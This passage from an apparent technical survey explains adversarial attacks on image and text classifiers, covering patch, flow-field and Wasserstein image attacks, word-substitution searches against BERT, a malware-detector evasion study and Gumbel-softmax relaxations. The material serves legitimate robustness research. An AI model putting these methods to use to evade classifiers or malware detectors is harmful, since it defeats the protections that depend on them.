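Many current image models are vision transformers, which usually have no sliding filters. ViT-B/16, a common one, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a fixed grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. It converts every patch into a vector using the same weights, and its later layers can relate any patch to any other.

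The argument about filters only partly applies here. Altering a whole patch allows the largest change in that patch's vector, so it still makes sense to keep the altered pixels together. A square of 50 by 50 pixels completely fills between four and nine patches, while the same number of scattered pixels would alter only about 5% of each patch. But a square is not necessarily the best shape. A strip of 16 by 144 pixels that lines up with the grid fills nine patches, as many as a 48 by 48 square of the same area. Once the squares have shrunk below 16 pixels, after 1,000 queries on the standard schedule, none can fill a patch.

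*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes RIBA, which trains a very small network during the attack to predict how well a perturbation will work and uses these predictions to improve the next perturbation it tries. Between queries to the target model, RIBA updates its perturbation generator 120 times. On ViT-B/16, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, it needed 22.5% fewer queries than Square Attack at the median.

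This is weak evidence that squares are a poor choice for attacking transformers. RIBA's lead over Square Attack was about as large on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, where RIBA needed a median of 50 queries on CIFAR-10 images and Square Attack needed 67. Part of the gap on the transformer may also come from the stripes Square Attack starts with rather than from its squares, since Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the stripes for convolutional networks.

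RIBA, the attack that did better on the transformer, also changes neighbouring pixels together, though it doesn't use squares. To save computation on ImageNet, it searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the photograph, so each value affects a region about 7 pixels wide.

*GreedyPixel* (2025) also attacks a vision transformer, but it sets one pixel at a time, trying all eight combinations of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ in the three colour channels. A direct test would repeat the ResNet-50 experiment on a transformer, with squares, strips and scattered pixels in otherwise identical attacks. Keeping pixels together seems likely to help on transformers too, but the evidence for squares in particular comes from convolutional networks.

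### Moving pixels instead of recolouring them

The methods so far use pixel position only to guide the search, and they still limit the size of the change by ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. These distances compare each pixel with the pixel at the same place in the original, so moving part of an image slightly can produce a large distance.

If a black image of 28 by 28 pixels contains a white vertical line one pixel wide, shifting the line one pixel to the right leaves the picture practically the same to a viewer. But the shift turns 28 pixels from white to black and another 28 from black to white. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is √56, or about 7.5. Changing the brightness of all 784 pixels by 0.27, more than a quarter of the full range, gives about the same ℓ2 distance. In a photograph, a shift has little effect on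 smooth areas such as sky but produces large differences at every sharp edge.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack. They leave the colours alone and search for a flow field, which assigns each pixel a small displacement $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$. Each pixel of the new image takes its brightness from the displaced location in the original. That location usually falls between pixels, so the attack blends the four nearest ones:

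$$x'_i = \sum_{q} x_q \,(1-|u_i-u_q|)\,(1-|v_i-v_q|)$$

Here $(u_i, v_i)$ is the location from which pixel $i$ takes its brightness, and $q$ runs over the four pixels around that location. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and its right-hand neighbour has 200. A displacement of 0.3 pixels to the right gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130, and a displacement of 0.31 gives 131. Brightness therefore changes smoothly with the displacement, so the attacker can compute gradients for the displacements just as for colours.

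The attack then minimizes the sum of two terms. One is Carlini and Wagner's function for reaching a chosen wrong label. The other penalizes neighbouring pixels that move differently:

$$\sum_{p}\;\sum_{q \text{ next to } p} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

This penalty measures how much the attack bends or tears the image, so it is zero if every pixel moves by the same amount, however far. The penalty is large when a few pixels move far and their neighbours stay still, so the displacements vary smoothly. They also tend to be largest near the edges of objects, because moving a pixel within an area of uniform colour changes nothing and the gradient there is zero.

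The attack made one standard network give the attacker's chosen wrong label for 99.56% of CIFAR-10 images, and a larger network for 98.84%. To check whether the changes were visible, Xiao and colleagues showed people 600 photographs, each beside its altered version for two seconds, and asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 judgements, people picked the altered version 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

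Adversarial training against pixel changes gave only partial protection. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on examples from projected gradient descent, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 21.4% of the time and the flow-field attack 49.19%. The pixel attacks had to stay within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 used in training, while the flow-field attack had no fixed limit, only the penalty, so these rates don't compare attacks of equal size. The photographs in the human study had fooled an Inception v3 network without this training. Adversarially trained networks may take larger and more visible distortions to fool.

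### The cost of moving brightness

The flow-field penalty gives no definite budget, so it can't answer how accurate a classifier remains under every change of a given size. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, used a distance that can. The Wasserstein distance treats an image as a heap of brightness and measures the least work that turns one heap into the other. Moving some brightness costs its amount times the distance it travels:

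$$W(x,x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j$$

$\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between them in pixels. The two conditions require everything that leaves the original image to arrive in the altered one. Wong and colleagues first scale each image so that its total brightness is 1.

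Shifting the white line by one pixel moves all the brightness by one pixel, so the distance is 1. With a limit of 0.1, an attacker can move 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels. Evening out the brightness of an image whose left half is lighter than its right can be a tiny change under ℓ∞, but it is a large change under this distance because the brightness has to travel across the image. Moving all of a single pixel's brightness to its neighbour is a very small change under this distance, although it may be the largest possible change under ℓ∞.

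The search is still projected gradient descent, but the projection is much harder. The attacker has to find the nearest image that the original can become within the budget, which requires a plan for moving brightness between pixels rather than a separate correction to each one. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, so a plan that covered every pair of values would have about 23 billion entries. Wong and colleagues allow brightness to move only within a 5 by 5 neighbourhood and its own colour channel, which leaves 25 entries per value, or under 4 million in total. They also replace the exact projection with a faster, approximate one. They add a term that favours spreading the brightness over many destinations, then solve the resulting problem by repeatedly rescaling the plan.

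With a budget of 0.1, this attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training with the same attack raised accuracy at that budget to 76%.

Both results depended on the approximation. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) attacked the same classifier using an exact projection and reduced its accuracy to 3.4% with a budget of 0.005, a twentieth of the original. The earlier attack left accuracy at 65.6% with the same budget, even after they had tuned its settings. A classifier trained with the earlier attack kept only 41.2% accuracy at that budget, below the 76% that Wong and colleagues had reported for a much larger one. Training with one of the stronger attacks raised this to 56.8%.

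Wu and colleagues traced the weakness by taking two random lists of 400 numbers, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 between them, and projecting one onto a budget of 1 around the other. The list was already within the budget, so the projection should have left it unchanged, but the approximate method moved it to a distance of between 0.36 and 0.56, depending on its settings. In an attack, this happens after every step, so each projection pulls the image back towards the original and undoes much of the progress. The output always stayed within the budget, so checking only the budget would not have revealed the problem.

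The approximation also gave a false impression of what these perturbations look like. Wong and colleagues had noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the image. Wu and colleagues found that the term that spreads the brightness caused this. With little or no spreading, the attack changed only a few pixels, and making the term stronger brought the shapes back.

Measuring change this way also makes it harder to keep an image valid. After a step of the attack, some pixels may be brighter than 1. An ℓ∞ attack lowers them to 1, but doing that here would reduce the image's total brightness, and the Wasserstein distance between images with different totals is undefined. The excess has to go to other pixels. As in a table where a total debt must equal the sum of its parts, the attacker cannot correct one feature without considering the others. Wu and colleagues correct the brightness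 in a final step that keeps the image within both the budget and the limit on each pixel. Without this step, accuracy at a budget of 0.005 would have been 0.2% instead of 3.4%, but some of the altered images would not have been valid.

### Patches

An adversarial patch is a change that stays within one region of the image but can be as strong as the attacker likes inside it. If $m$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $p$ is the pattern on the patch, the altered image is

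$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The attacker follows the gradient for $p$ in the usual way, but only the pixels inside the region can change. If the patch has to work as a printed object, the attacker averages the gradient over many positions, angles and lighting conditions.

The usual distances describe patches badly. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph, but its ℓ2 distance can be as high as 87. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 that changes every value in the photograph has an ℓ2 distance of only about 12. The ℓ0 distance measures how much of the image has changed, but it is the same for a compact patch as for 2,500 pixels scattered over the whole image. An attacker could print the patch and stick it to an object, but couldn't do this with the scattered pixels.

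Unlike a faint perturbation, a patch is easy to see, but it keeps the correct label because it doesn't change what the object is. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. Wong and colleagues mention similar visible attacks, including printed glasses that fool face recognition and graffiti that fools traffic-sign classifiers. They point out that some of this work still used an ordinary pixel distance with a large budget, although a different measure would describe such changes more naturally.

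The smallest possible patch is a single pixel. Roith and colleagues used several search methods to choose the position and colour of one pixel, with up to 10,000 queries per photograph. The best success rates were 7.5% on Inception v3 and 11.1% on VGG-16. Pixel positions are discrete, so they searched over two continuous coordinates between 0 and 1 and rounded them down to a pixel position. However, the loss showed only weak structure, with little to indicate which way to move the pixel.

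## Discrete features: searching over substitutions

Projected gradient descent can't directly replace one word with another, because a slightly shifted embedding usually matches no word. Suppose a model represents "good" by the embedding (1.0, 0.5), and a gradient step moves this to (0.96, 0.52). Moving to the nearest word's embedding would usually restore "good", because the step is much shorter than the distance between words. A longer step could reach another word, but the gradient is a poor estimate of how the loss changes over that distance.

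Attackers therefore search over lists of candidates, usually synonyms or words that fit the context. If a review has 20 words and each has 10 candidates, there are 200 ways to change one word. There are 190 pairs of words and 100 ways to replace each pair, which makes 19,000 double changes. For three words, the number is

$$\binom{20}{3} \times 10^3 = 1{,}140 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}140{,}000$$

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of ways to change one or more words as $(T+1)^W - 1$, where $W is the number of words and $T$ the number of candidates for each. In this example, that is about 6.7 × 10²⁰. At 1,000 queries per second, an attacker could try every three-word change in 19 minutes, but trying every possible change would take about 21 billion years.

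### Estimating a substitution from the gradient

A white-box attacker can still use the gradient to see which substitutions look promising. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate the effect of every possible substitution from a single gradient. Replacing value $a$ with value $b$ at position $i$ changes the one-hot entry for $a$ by −1 and the entry for $b$ by +1. Multiplying each change by its slope gives

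$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The model uses the one-hot row to look up an embedding, $e_a$ or $e_b$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, the slope for $b$ is $e_b \cdot g_i$, and the estimate becomes

$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i$$

Suppose the gradient at "good" is (−2, 1). Replacing "good" with "decent", whose embedding is (0.2, 0.3), changes the embedding by (−0.8, −0.2). The estimated rise in the loss is (−0.8)(−2) + (−0.2)(1) = 1.4.

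The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from one word to the other. Suppose instead that the loss bends, and the real change is lower than the estimate by 1.5 times the squared length of the step:

| Replacement for "good" | Embedding | Length of step | Estimated change in loss | Real change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decent | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.82 | +1.4 | +0.38 |
| fine | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.45 | +1.0 | +0.70 |
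| great | (1.4, 0.7) | 0.45 | −0.6 | −0.90 |

The estimate ranks "decent" first, but "fine" is the better choice. With an image, the attacker could take a small part of the step and recompute the gradient. There is no word a small part of the way to "decent", so the attacker should use the estimates to shortlist words and then run the model on each one. Here, two runs are enough to find "fine".

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, also objected to the estimate because the embeddings of synonyms can be far apart. They compared three attacks on a convolutional text classifier, each using the same candidate replacements and changing at most 20% of the words. Their method uses the size of the gradient to select up to five words at a time, then runs the model to choose the replacements.

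| Method | Success, fake news | Success, spam | Success, Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate alone | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Model runs alone, one word at a time | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient picks words, model runs pick replacements | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The combined method also took about a quarter as long as using model runs alone. But the classifier randomly switched off 5% of its units during the attack, which made its outputs noisy. Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise can hide the effect of changing a single word, so changing words one at a time might work better against a classifier without the noise.

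The estimate's main advantage is speed. A 200-character news item written in a 70-character alphabet allows 13,800 single-character substitutions, or flips. One forward and one backward pass give estimates for all of them, whereas measuring their effects would take 13,800 queries.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that reads news items character by character. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's answer from World (57% confidence) to Science and Technology (95%). When they allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters, the attack produced a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of items. People could still read the altered items, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

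HotFlip succeeded on only 2% of the reviews that a word-level classifier had labelled correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues had required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, which left few options. Researchers also use gradient-guided substitution on language-model prompts. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* that the gradient typically serves only as guidance there.

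### Greedy, beam and genetic search

Most attacks need more than one substitution, and the effect of one can depend on another. Greedy search ignores this dependence when choosing the first substitution. It tries every single change and keeps the best one, then tries every change to the remaining words, repeating until the model makes an error. In the 20-word review, three rounds take 200 + 190 + 180 = 570 queries, while trying every combination of three changes would take more than a million.

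Greedy search can miss substitutions that work well only together. Suppose substitutions A, B and C raise the probability of a wrong label by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.05 on their own. A and B together raise it by 0.16, A and C by 0.15, and B and C by 0.40. Greedy search starts with A, so the best pair it can reach raises the probability by only 0.16.

Beam search keeps several versions of the text after each round instead of one. With a beam width of 2, it would keep the versions with A and with B, try adding C to both, and find the 0.40. The number of queries grows with the width. At a width of 8, three rounds on the 20-word review take up to 200 + 8 × 190 + 8 × 180 = 3,160 queries. *BeamAttack* (2023) also ranks the best versions from the previous round alongside the new ones, so it can keep an earlier text if the new ones are worse.

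Widening the beam soon brings little benefit. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) varied the width on 30 passages, setting the number of candidates per word equal to the beam width. Going from 10 to 20 raised the success rate from 93% to 100% and the average number of queries from 531 to 1,334. At a width of 100, the attack needed 16,500 queries per passage, and the extra queries only made the altered texts score somewhat higher for similarity to the originals.

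HotFlip combines beam search with the gradient estimate. With a beam of width $b$, making $r$ flips takes about $br$ forward and backward passes. Measuring every flip in a text of $L$ characters with an alphabet of size $|V|$ would take about $brL|V|$ queries. For five flips, a beam width of 10, 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 50 forward and backward passes, compared with about 700,000 queries to measure every flip.

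Genetic search keeps a whole population of altered texts. In the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, it works as follows:

1. Make 60 copies of the text. In each, pick a word at random and replace it with its best candidate.
2. Pick pairs of texts as parents, favouring those closest to fooling the model.
3. Build a new text from each pair by taking every word at random from one parent or the other.
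4. Pick a random word in the new text and replace it with its best candidate.
5. Repeat from step 2 for up to 20 generations, always keeping the best text so far.

Two parents may have useful changes in different places, and a new text can combine those changes. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes another version, which keeps neighbouring changes together by cutting both parents at one point and joining the beginning of one to the end of the other. With 10 candidates per word, 60 texts need about 600 queries per generation, or 12,000 over the full 20 generations.

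The common method that needs the fewest queries decides in advance the order in which to replace words. The attacker masks or deletes each word in turn, ranks the words by how much this lowers the probability of the correct label, and replaces the highest-ranked words first. Making three changes to the 20-word review takes 20 queries to rank the words and 10 for each replacement, or 50 in total.

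Yoo and colleagues compared these methods using identical lists of candidates from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The results below are for BERT, an early transformer language model, trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. Particle swarm search, another population method, moves each text towards its own best earlier version and the best text in the population.

| Search | Success, short film reviews | Average queries | Success, longer Yelp reviews | Average queries |
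|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.4% | 24 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Order of importance | 55.6% | 40 | 55.3% | 232 |
| Greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam, width 8 | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Greedy search needed about 21 times as many queries on the longer reviews, while ranking by importance needed six times as many. On a longer text, greedy search has more words to try in each round and often requires more rounds. Its number of queries can therefore grow with the square of the text's length, while the number for ranking grows in proportion to the length.

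Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidate list, genetic search used more queries than beam search in 11 but had a higher success rate in only one.

The candidate list mattered more than the search method. On the Yelp reviews, greedy search succeeded 39.5% of the time when the candidates were near neighbours in an embedding space, 63.2% when they came from WordNet and 93.2% when they came from HowNet, another database of word meanings. When an attack introduces both a new search method and a new list, a more permissive list can therefore be mistaken for a better search method.

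This makes a more recent result for genetic search hard to interpret. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) tested their attack, GAversary, on short film reviews. It reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE, an earlier attack that takes its candidates from a language model, reduced it to 36.5%. But GAversary used about twice as many queries (133 compared with 63) and changed more of the words (20.7% compared with 13.7%).

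The two attacks also choose replacements from different lists of candidates, and GAversary doesn't require a replacement to have the same part of speech or a similar meaning. In one review it changed "over the screen" to "over per screen", a kind of mistake that Singh and colleagues saw several times. The looser lists probably explain much of the difference, since genetic search had no such advantage when Yoo and colleagues kept the lists the same.

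### When greedy search comes close to the best

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set of substitutions is NP-hard even for some simple classifiers, so no known efficient method always finds it. But greedy search is guaranteed to come close to the best result if the substitutions have diminishing returns.

Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the attacker's chosen wrong label that replacements for the words in $S$ can achieve. The function $f$ is submodular if, for any set $X$ inside a larger set $Y$ and any word $i$ outside both,

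$$f(X \cup \{i\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{i\}) - f(Y)$$

In other words, changing word $i$ helps at least as much when the attacker has changed few other words as when they have changed many. Substitutions A, B and C break this condition, because C adds 0.05 on its own but 0.34 after B.

If $f$ is submodular, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase. Suppose the attacker may change $m$ words. Diminishing returns imply that some word in the best set would close at least $1/m$ of the remaining gap to the best result. Greedy search picks a word that does at least as well, so after $m$ rounds the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/m)^m$ of the original, which is less than $1/e$.

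For three words, the guarantee is slightly better, at about 70% of the best possible increase, but it doesn't ensure a successful attack. If the best three changes would raise a wrong label's probability from 0.05 to 0.60, greedy search is only guaranteed to raise it to about 0.44, which is too low to change a two-label classifier's answer.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can calculate $f(S)$. For a set of three words with 10 candidate replacements each, this can take 1,000 model runs, because changing one word may change the best replacement for another. Ordinary greedy search keeps its earlier replacements, so the guarantee applies directly only if the best replacement for each word doesn't depend on the others.

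Lei and colleagues prove that $f$ is submodular for two kinds of text classifier, but the conditions are narrow:

- **A convolutional network** must have filters that never overlap as they move along the text and no negative weights in its final layer. Every replacement must also raise the response of every filter, or at least not lower it.
- **A recurrent network**, which reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward, must carry only a single number, with positive weights. Its activation function, which it applies at each step, must never fall and never become steeper.

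Real classifiers rarely meet these conditions. The recurrent network in Lei and colleagues' own experiments had 512 hidden units rather than one, and the common activation functions ReLU, tanh and sigmoid all get steeper at some point as their input increases.

Greedy search can work well even without diminishing returns. In a linear classifier, each replacement adds a fixed amount to the score, so greedy search finds the best set. The gains in probability can still grow with each replacement. If two replacements each add 2 to a score of −4, logistic regression converts the scores −4, −2 and 0 into probabilities of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, so the second replacement raises the probability far more than the first.

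Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular. In their results above, greedy search came within 6.4 percentage points of beam search. This is only indirect evidence of submodularity, since beam search may also have missed the best combinations.

### The Greedy Attack and the Gumbel Attack

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) splits the search into choosing positions and choosing replacements. Greedy Attack masks each of the $d$ features in turn and picks the $k$ whose masking most affects the classifier's output. It then goes through these positions one by one, tries every value in a fixed list $W'$ and keeps the best. This takes about $d + k|W'|$ runs of the model.

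For film reviews, the researchers cut or padded each text to 400 words and used the 500 most frequent words as replacements. Changing two words therefore takes about 400 + 2 × 500 = 1,400 runs, while trying every pair of positions and replacements would take about 20 billion.

The Gumbel Attack avoids most of these runs by training two networks in advance, one to choose which positions to change and one to choose the replacements. Training uses a continuous approximation of these discrete choices so that gradients can pass through them. The trained networks can then alter a new text without running the target model.

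Yang and colleagues tested both attacks on a convolutional network for film reviews, a recurrent network that sorted questions and answers into ten topics, and a convolutional network that read news items character by character. They measured how often each network gave the same answer as before the attack.

Changing two words reduced the film-review classifier's accuracy by 75% under the Greedy Attack and by 25% under the Gumbel Attack. The Greedy Attack reduced the news classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing by changing five characters. It was the most effective method on all three classifiers. On the topic classifier, the Gumbel Attack did worse than a simpler method that used gradients to choose both the positions and the replacements.

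The Gumbel Attack was the fastest method, even counting its training time averaged over the test texts. Its altered film reviews also fooled other classifiers at similar rates, while the Greedy Attack's became less effective. Perhaps the Greedy Attack relies more on one model's peculiarities because it tests every replacement on that model.

People also found some of the altered film reviews harder to classify. On reviews where both attacks had succeeded, human accuracy fell by 10.5% for the Greedy Attack and 7.5% for the Gumbel Attack. Replacements from the list of frequent words aren't checked for meaning, and in one positive review the attack changed "less than subtle" to "less than worst". Most of the classifier's errors still came from changes that didn't mislead people.

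Masking each word in turn takes many queries when the text is long. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) instead remove groups of neighbouring words, much as an image attack can test a tile of pixels with one query. They compared several ways of doing this on six classifiers, from the small DistilBERT to Llama 3, always using WordNet synonyms as substitutes.

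The simplest version removes each half of the text in turn, continues with the half that matters more, and repeats until one word is left. In a 215-word film review, this finds a word in about 16 queries, whereas testing every word takes 215. But against DistilBERT, the whole attack needed 484 queries on average, compared with 425 when testing every word. It has to search again for each additional word, and it seems to find less influential words, since it changed 9% of the text rather than 7%.

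A hybrid method did better. It first finds the most important sentence, narrows the search within it by thirds, and tests single words once the segment is short enough. Against DistilBERT it needed 362 queries and succeeded on 98% of reviews, compared with 99% when testing every word. But against Llama 3 the same settings took 454 queries, slightly more than the 430 needed to test every word. The best of the other versions needed 415. Grouping is less reliable for text than for images because adjacent words often have very different effects on the model's answer.

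### Insertions and deletions

Substitutions leave every other word or character where it was. An insertion or deletion moves everything after it, so one edit can change many positions. Suppose a model gives each word a row of character slots, and the attacker inserts an "x" into "mood":

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | m | o | o | d | blank |
| After | m | o | x | o | d |

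HotFlip treats this as three flips, in slots 3, 4 and 5. It adds up their estimated effects and divides by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the combined change for $N$ flips, so that an insertion near the start of a word doesn't score higher merely because it shifts more characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues' classifier has separate slots for each word, so the shift stops at the end of the word. In a classifier that reads the text as one continuous row of characters, the shift would run to the end of the text.

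The estimate is less reliable for insertions and deletions because it adds up several long steps. A convolutional network can often recognise the same letters one place further along, so the real effect of the shift may be small even if the estimates for the individual flips are large. Insertions and deletions also take longer to evaluate, so Ebrahimi and colleagues left them out of adversarial training. *White-to-Black* (2019), which trains a model on examples from HotFlip, also uses only flips. When all three edits were allowed, about 80% of HotFlip's edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

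The same problem arises when an attacker rewrites a whole sentence. The new sentence usually has a different number of words, so gradients computed on the old text may correspond to the wrong positions. Lei and colleagues therefore choose sentence rewrites by running the model and use gradients only to select individual words. In their attack on a recurrent classifier for Yelp reviews, changing up to 10% of the words succeeded on about 5% of reviews, but first rewriting up to 60% of the sentences raised this to almost 60%.

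Deleting words can make an attack more effective, but it can also ruin the text. Fazla and colleagues' beam search can replace a word, delete it or leave it unchanged. Against an adversarially trained propaganda classifier, it succeeded on 97% of texts with about 10,300 queries each. BERT-Attack, an earlier method that replaces words in order of importance, succeeded on 32% with 118 queries.

Human evaluators then judged a sample of the beam search's altered texts, nearly all from attacks on an adversarially trained fact-checking classifier. In their judgment, 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. In one text, a band that had "stopped being together" instead "stopped being pants". Fazla and colleagues suspect that deletions caused many of the nonsensical results. They attribute the changed meanings to candidates from a language model, which suggests words that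 fit the sentence but may not mean the same as the original.

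## Continuous relaxations of discrete choices

A relaxation replaces a discrete choice with a continuous quantity, such as a blend of several words. The attacker improves this quantity by following gradients, then converts it back into a real word or category. This lets the attacker search in short steps and recompute the gradient after each one, instead of relying on a single estimate as HotFlip does. Although a blend means nothing to a reader, a language model can process it because its layers do arithmetic on embeddings, whether or not those embeddings belong to words.

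The return to real words is the hard part.

### Blends and the discretization gap

Suppose the attacker gives each candidate word $j$ at some position a probability $\pi_j$. The model then receives the weighted average of the candidates' embeddings:

$$e(\pi) = \sum_j \pi_j\, e_j$$

If one candidate has a probability of 1, the blend is exactly that word's embedding. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, so attackers usually optimize unrestricted coefficients $\theta_j$ and convert them with the softmax function, $\pi_j = e^{\theta_j} / \sum_v e^{\theta_v}$.

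Take three candidates, A, B and C, whose embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1 and 4, and a classifier that errs whenever the value is above 1. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.1$$

The attack seems to have worked, but only C, the least likely of the three words, fools the classifier. Rounding to the most likely word gives A, which has a value of 0, and the classifier is correct again. Choosing the word nearest to 1.1 gives B, whose value is slightly too low to fool the classifier.

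This is the same discretization gap that rounding causes in 8-bit images, except that words are much further apart than brightness levels. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a bound on the loss for a different attack, one that puts whole-number weights on training records. If $F$ is the quantity the attacker wants to make small, $w$ the relaxed solution and $\hat w$ the rounded one, then

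$$F(\hat w) - F(w) \;\le\; \nabla F(w)^\top(\hat w - w) + \frac{\xi}{2}\,\|\hat w - w\|_2^2$$

where $\xi$ limits how fast the slope of $F$ can change. The last term grows with the square of the rounding distance, so a relaxed solution should end up close to a real one.

### Getting back to real words

One remedy is to draw words at random according to their probabilities. In the example, each draw has a 20% chance of picking C, so ten draws have an 89% chance of including it at least once. Another is to run the model on each real candidate and keep the best one, which finds C in three runs. With many positions, there are too many combinations to run them all, so the attacker has to use the relaxed solution to choose which to try.

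*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) shows how much this second remedy can matter. The paper's classifiers detect malicious Android apps from 10,000 features, each 1 if the app has some property and 0 if it doesn't. Carlini and Wagner's attack tends to change many such features by small fractions. If it raises 20 features from 0 to 0.3, the total change equals six full flips, but rounding at 0.5 returns all 20 to 0.

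Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead sort the features by how far the attack moved them, flip them one at a time in that order, and run the detector after each flip until it labels the app harmless. Against an ordinary neural network, this raised the attack's success rate to 100%, from 49.45% with the better of two standard rounding methods. Against PAD-SMA, the strongest defence they tested, the rate rose from 8.25% to 36.82%.

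The attacker can also require the blend to succeed by a margin. If the search in the example has to reach 2.5 instead of 1, C must have a probability of at least one half, because a blend of B and C has the value $1 + 3\pi_C$ and giving A any probability lowers that value. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops close to the point where the classifier's output changes, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attribute its losses in rounding to this. Versions of projected gradient descent that went further past that point lost less.

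### The Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

These remedies apply mainly at the end of the search, whereas the Gumbel-softmax brings real words into the search itself. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) used it to build their gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. GBDA searches for a probability distribution over texts whose samples have a low adversarial loss, meaning that they tend to fool the model.

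In principle this objective has no discretization gap. The average loss over real texts can't be better than the loss of the best text among them, so a good distribution always contains a good text. But drawing a word is a jump, with no gradient to follow. GBDA therefore approximates each draw by

$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\theta_v + g_v)/T\big)}$$

Each $g_j$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which the attacker can generate as $-\ln(-\ln u)$ from a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. With this noise, the probability that word $j$ has the largest $\theta_j + g_j$ is exactly its softmax probability $\pi_j$. The temperature $T$ determines how close the result is to a single word.

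In the example, suppose the noise for A, B and C is 0.2, −0.3 and 1.5. At a temperature of 1, their shares become 0.35, 0.13 and 0.52, which is still a blend. At 0.1, they become 0.02, 0.00 and 0.98, which is nearly the real word C. Other noise draws favour A or B, so at a low temperature the search evaluates the real words almost individually and can't rely on a mixture that no text contains.

However, a low temperature weakens the gradient. Without noise, the slope of A's share with respect to its own coefficient is $\pi_A(1-\pi_A)/T$, with $\pi_A$ now computed at temperature $T$. The slope is 0.25 at a temperature of 1, 0.06 at 0.1 and 0.0007 at 0.05. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports the same problem for a softmax relaxation without noise, where the gradient almost vanishes if the starting probabilities are nearly one-hot.

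In annealing, the attacker starts with smooth blends of words and gradually forces them towards single words, either by lowering the temperature or by penalizing spread-out probabilities. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses such a penalty, whose weight changes during the search, to attack models that score the steps of a chain of reasoning.

Lowering the temperature too early can favour the wrong word. In the example, still without noise, the gradient at a temperature of 1 raises C's coefficient and slightly lowers B's. At 0.1, A dominates the blend and C's share is tiny, so the gradient for B is about 14 times as large as the gradient for C. The search would then move towards B, which doesn't fool the classifier.

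### GBDA against text classifiers

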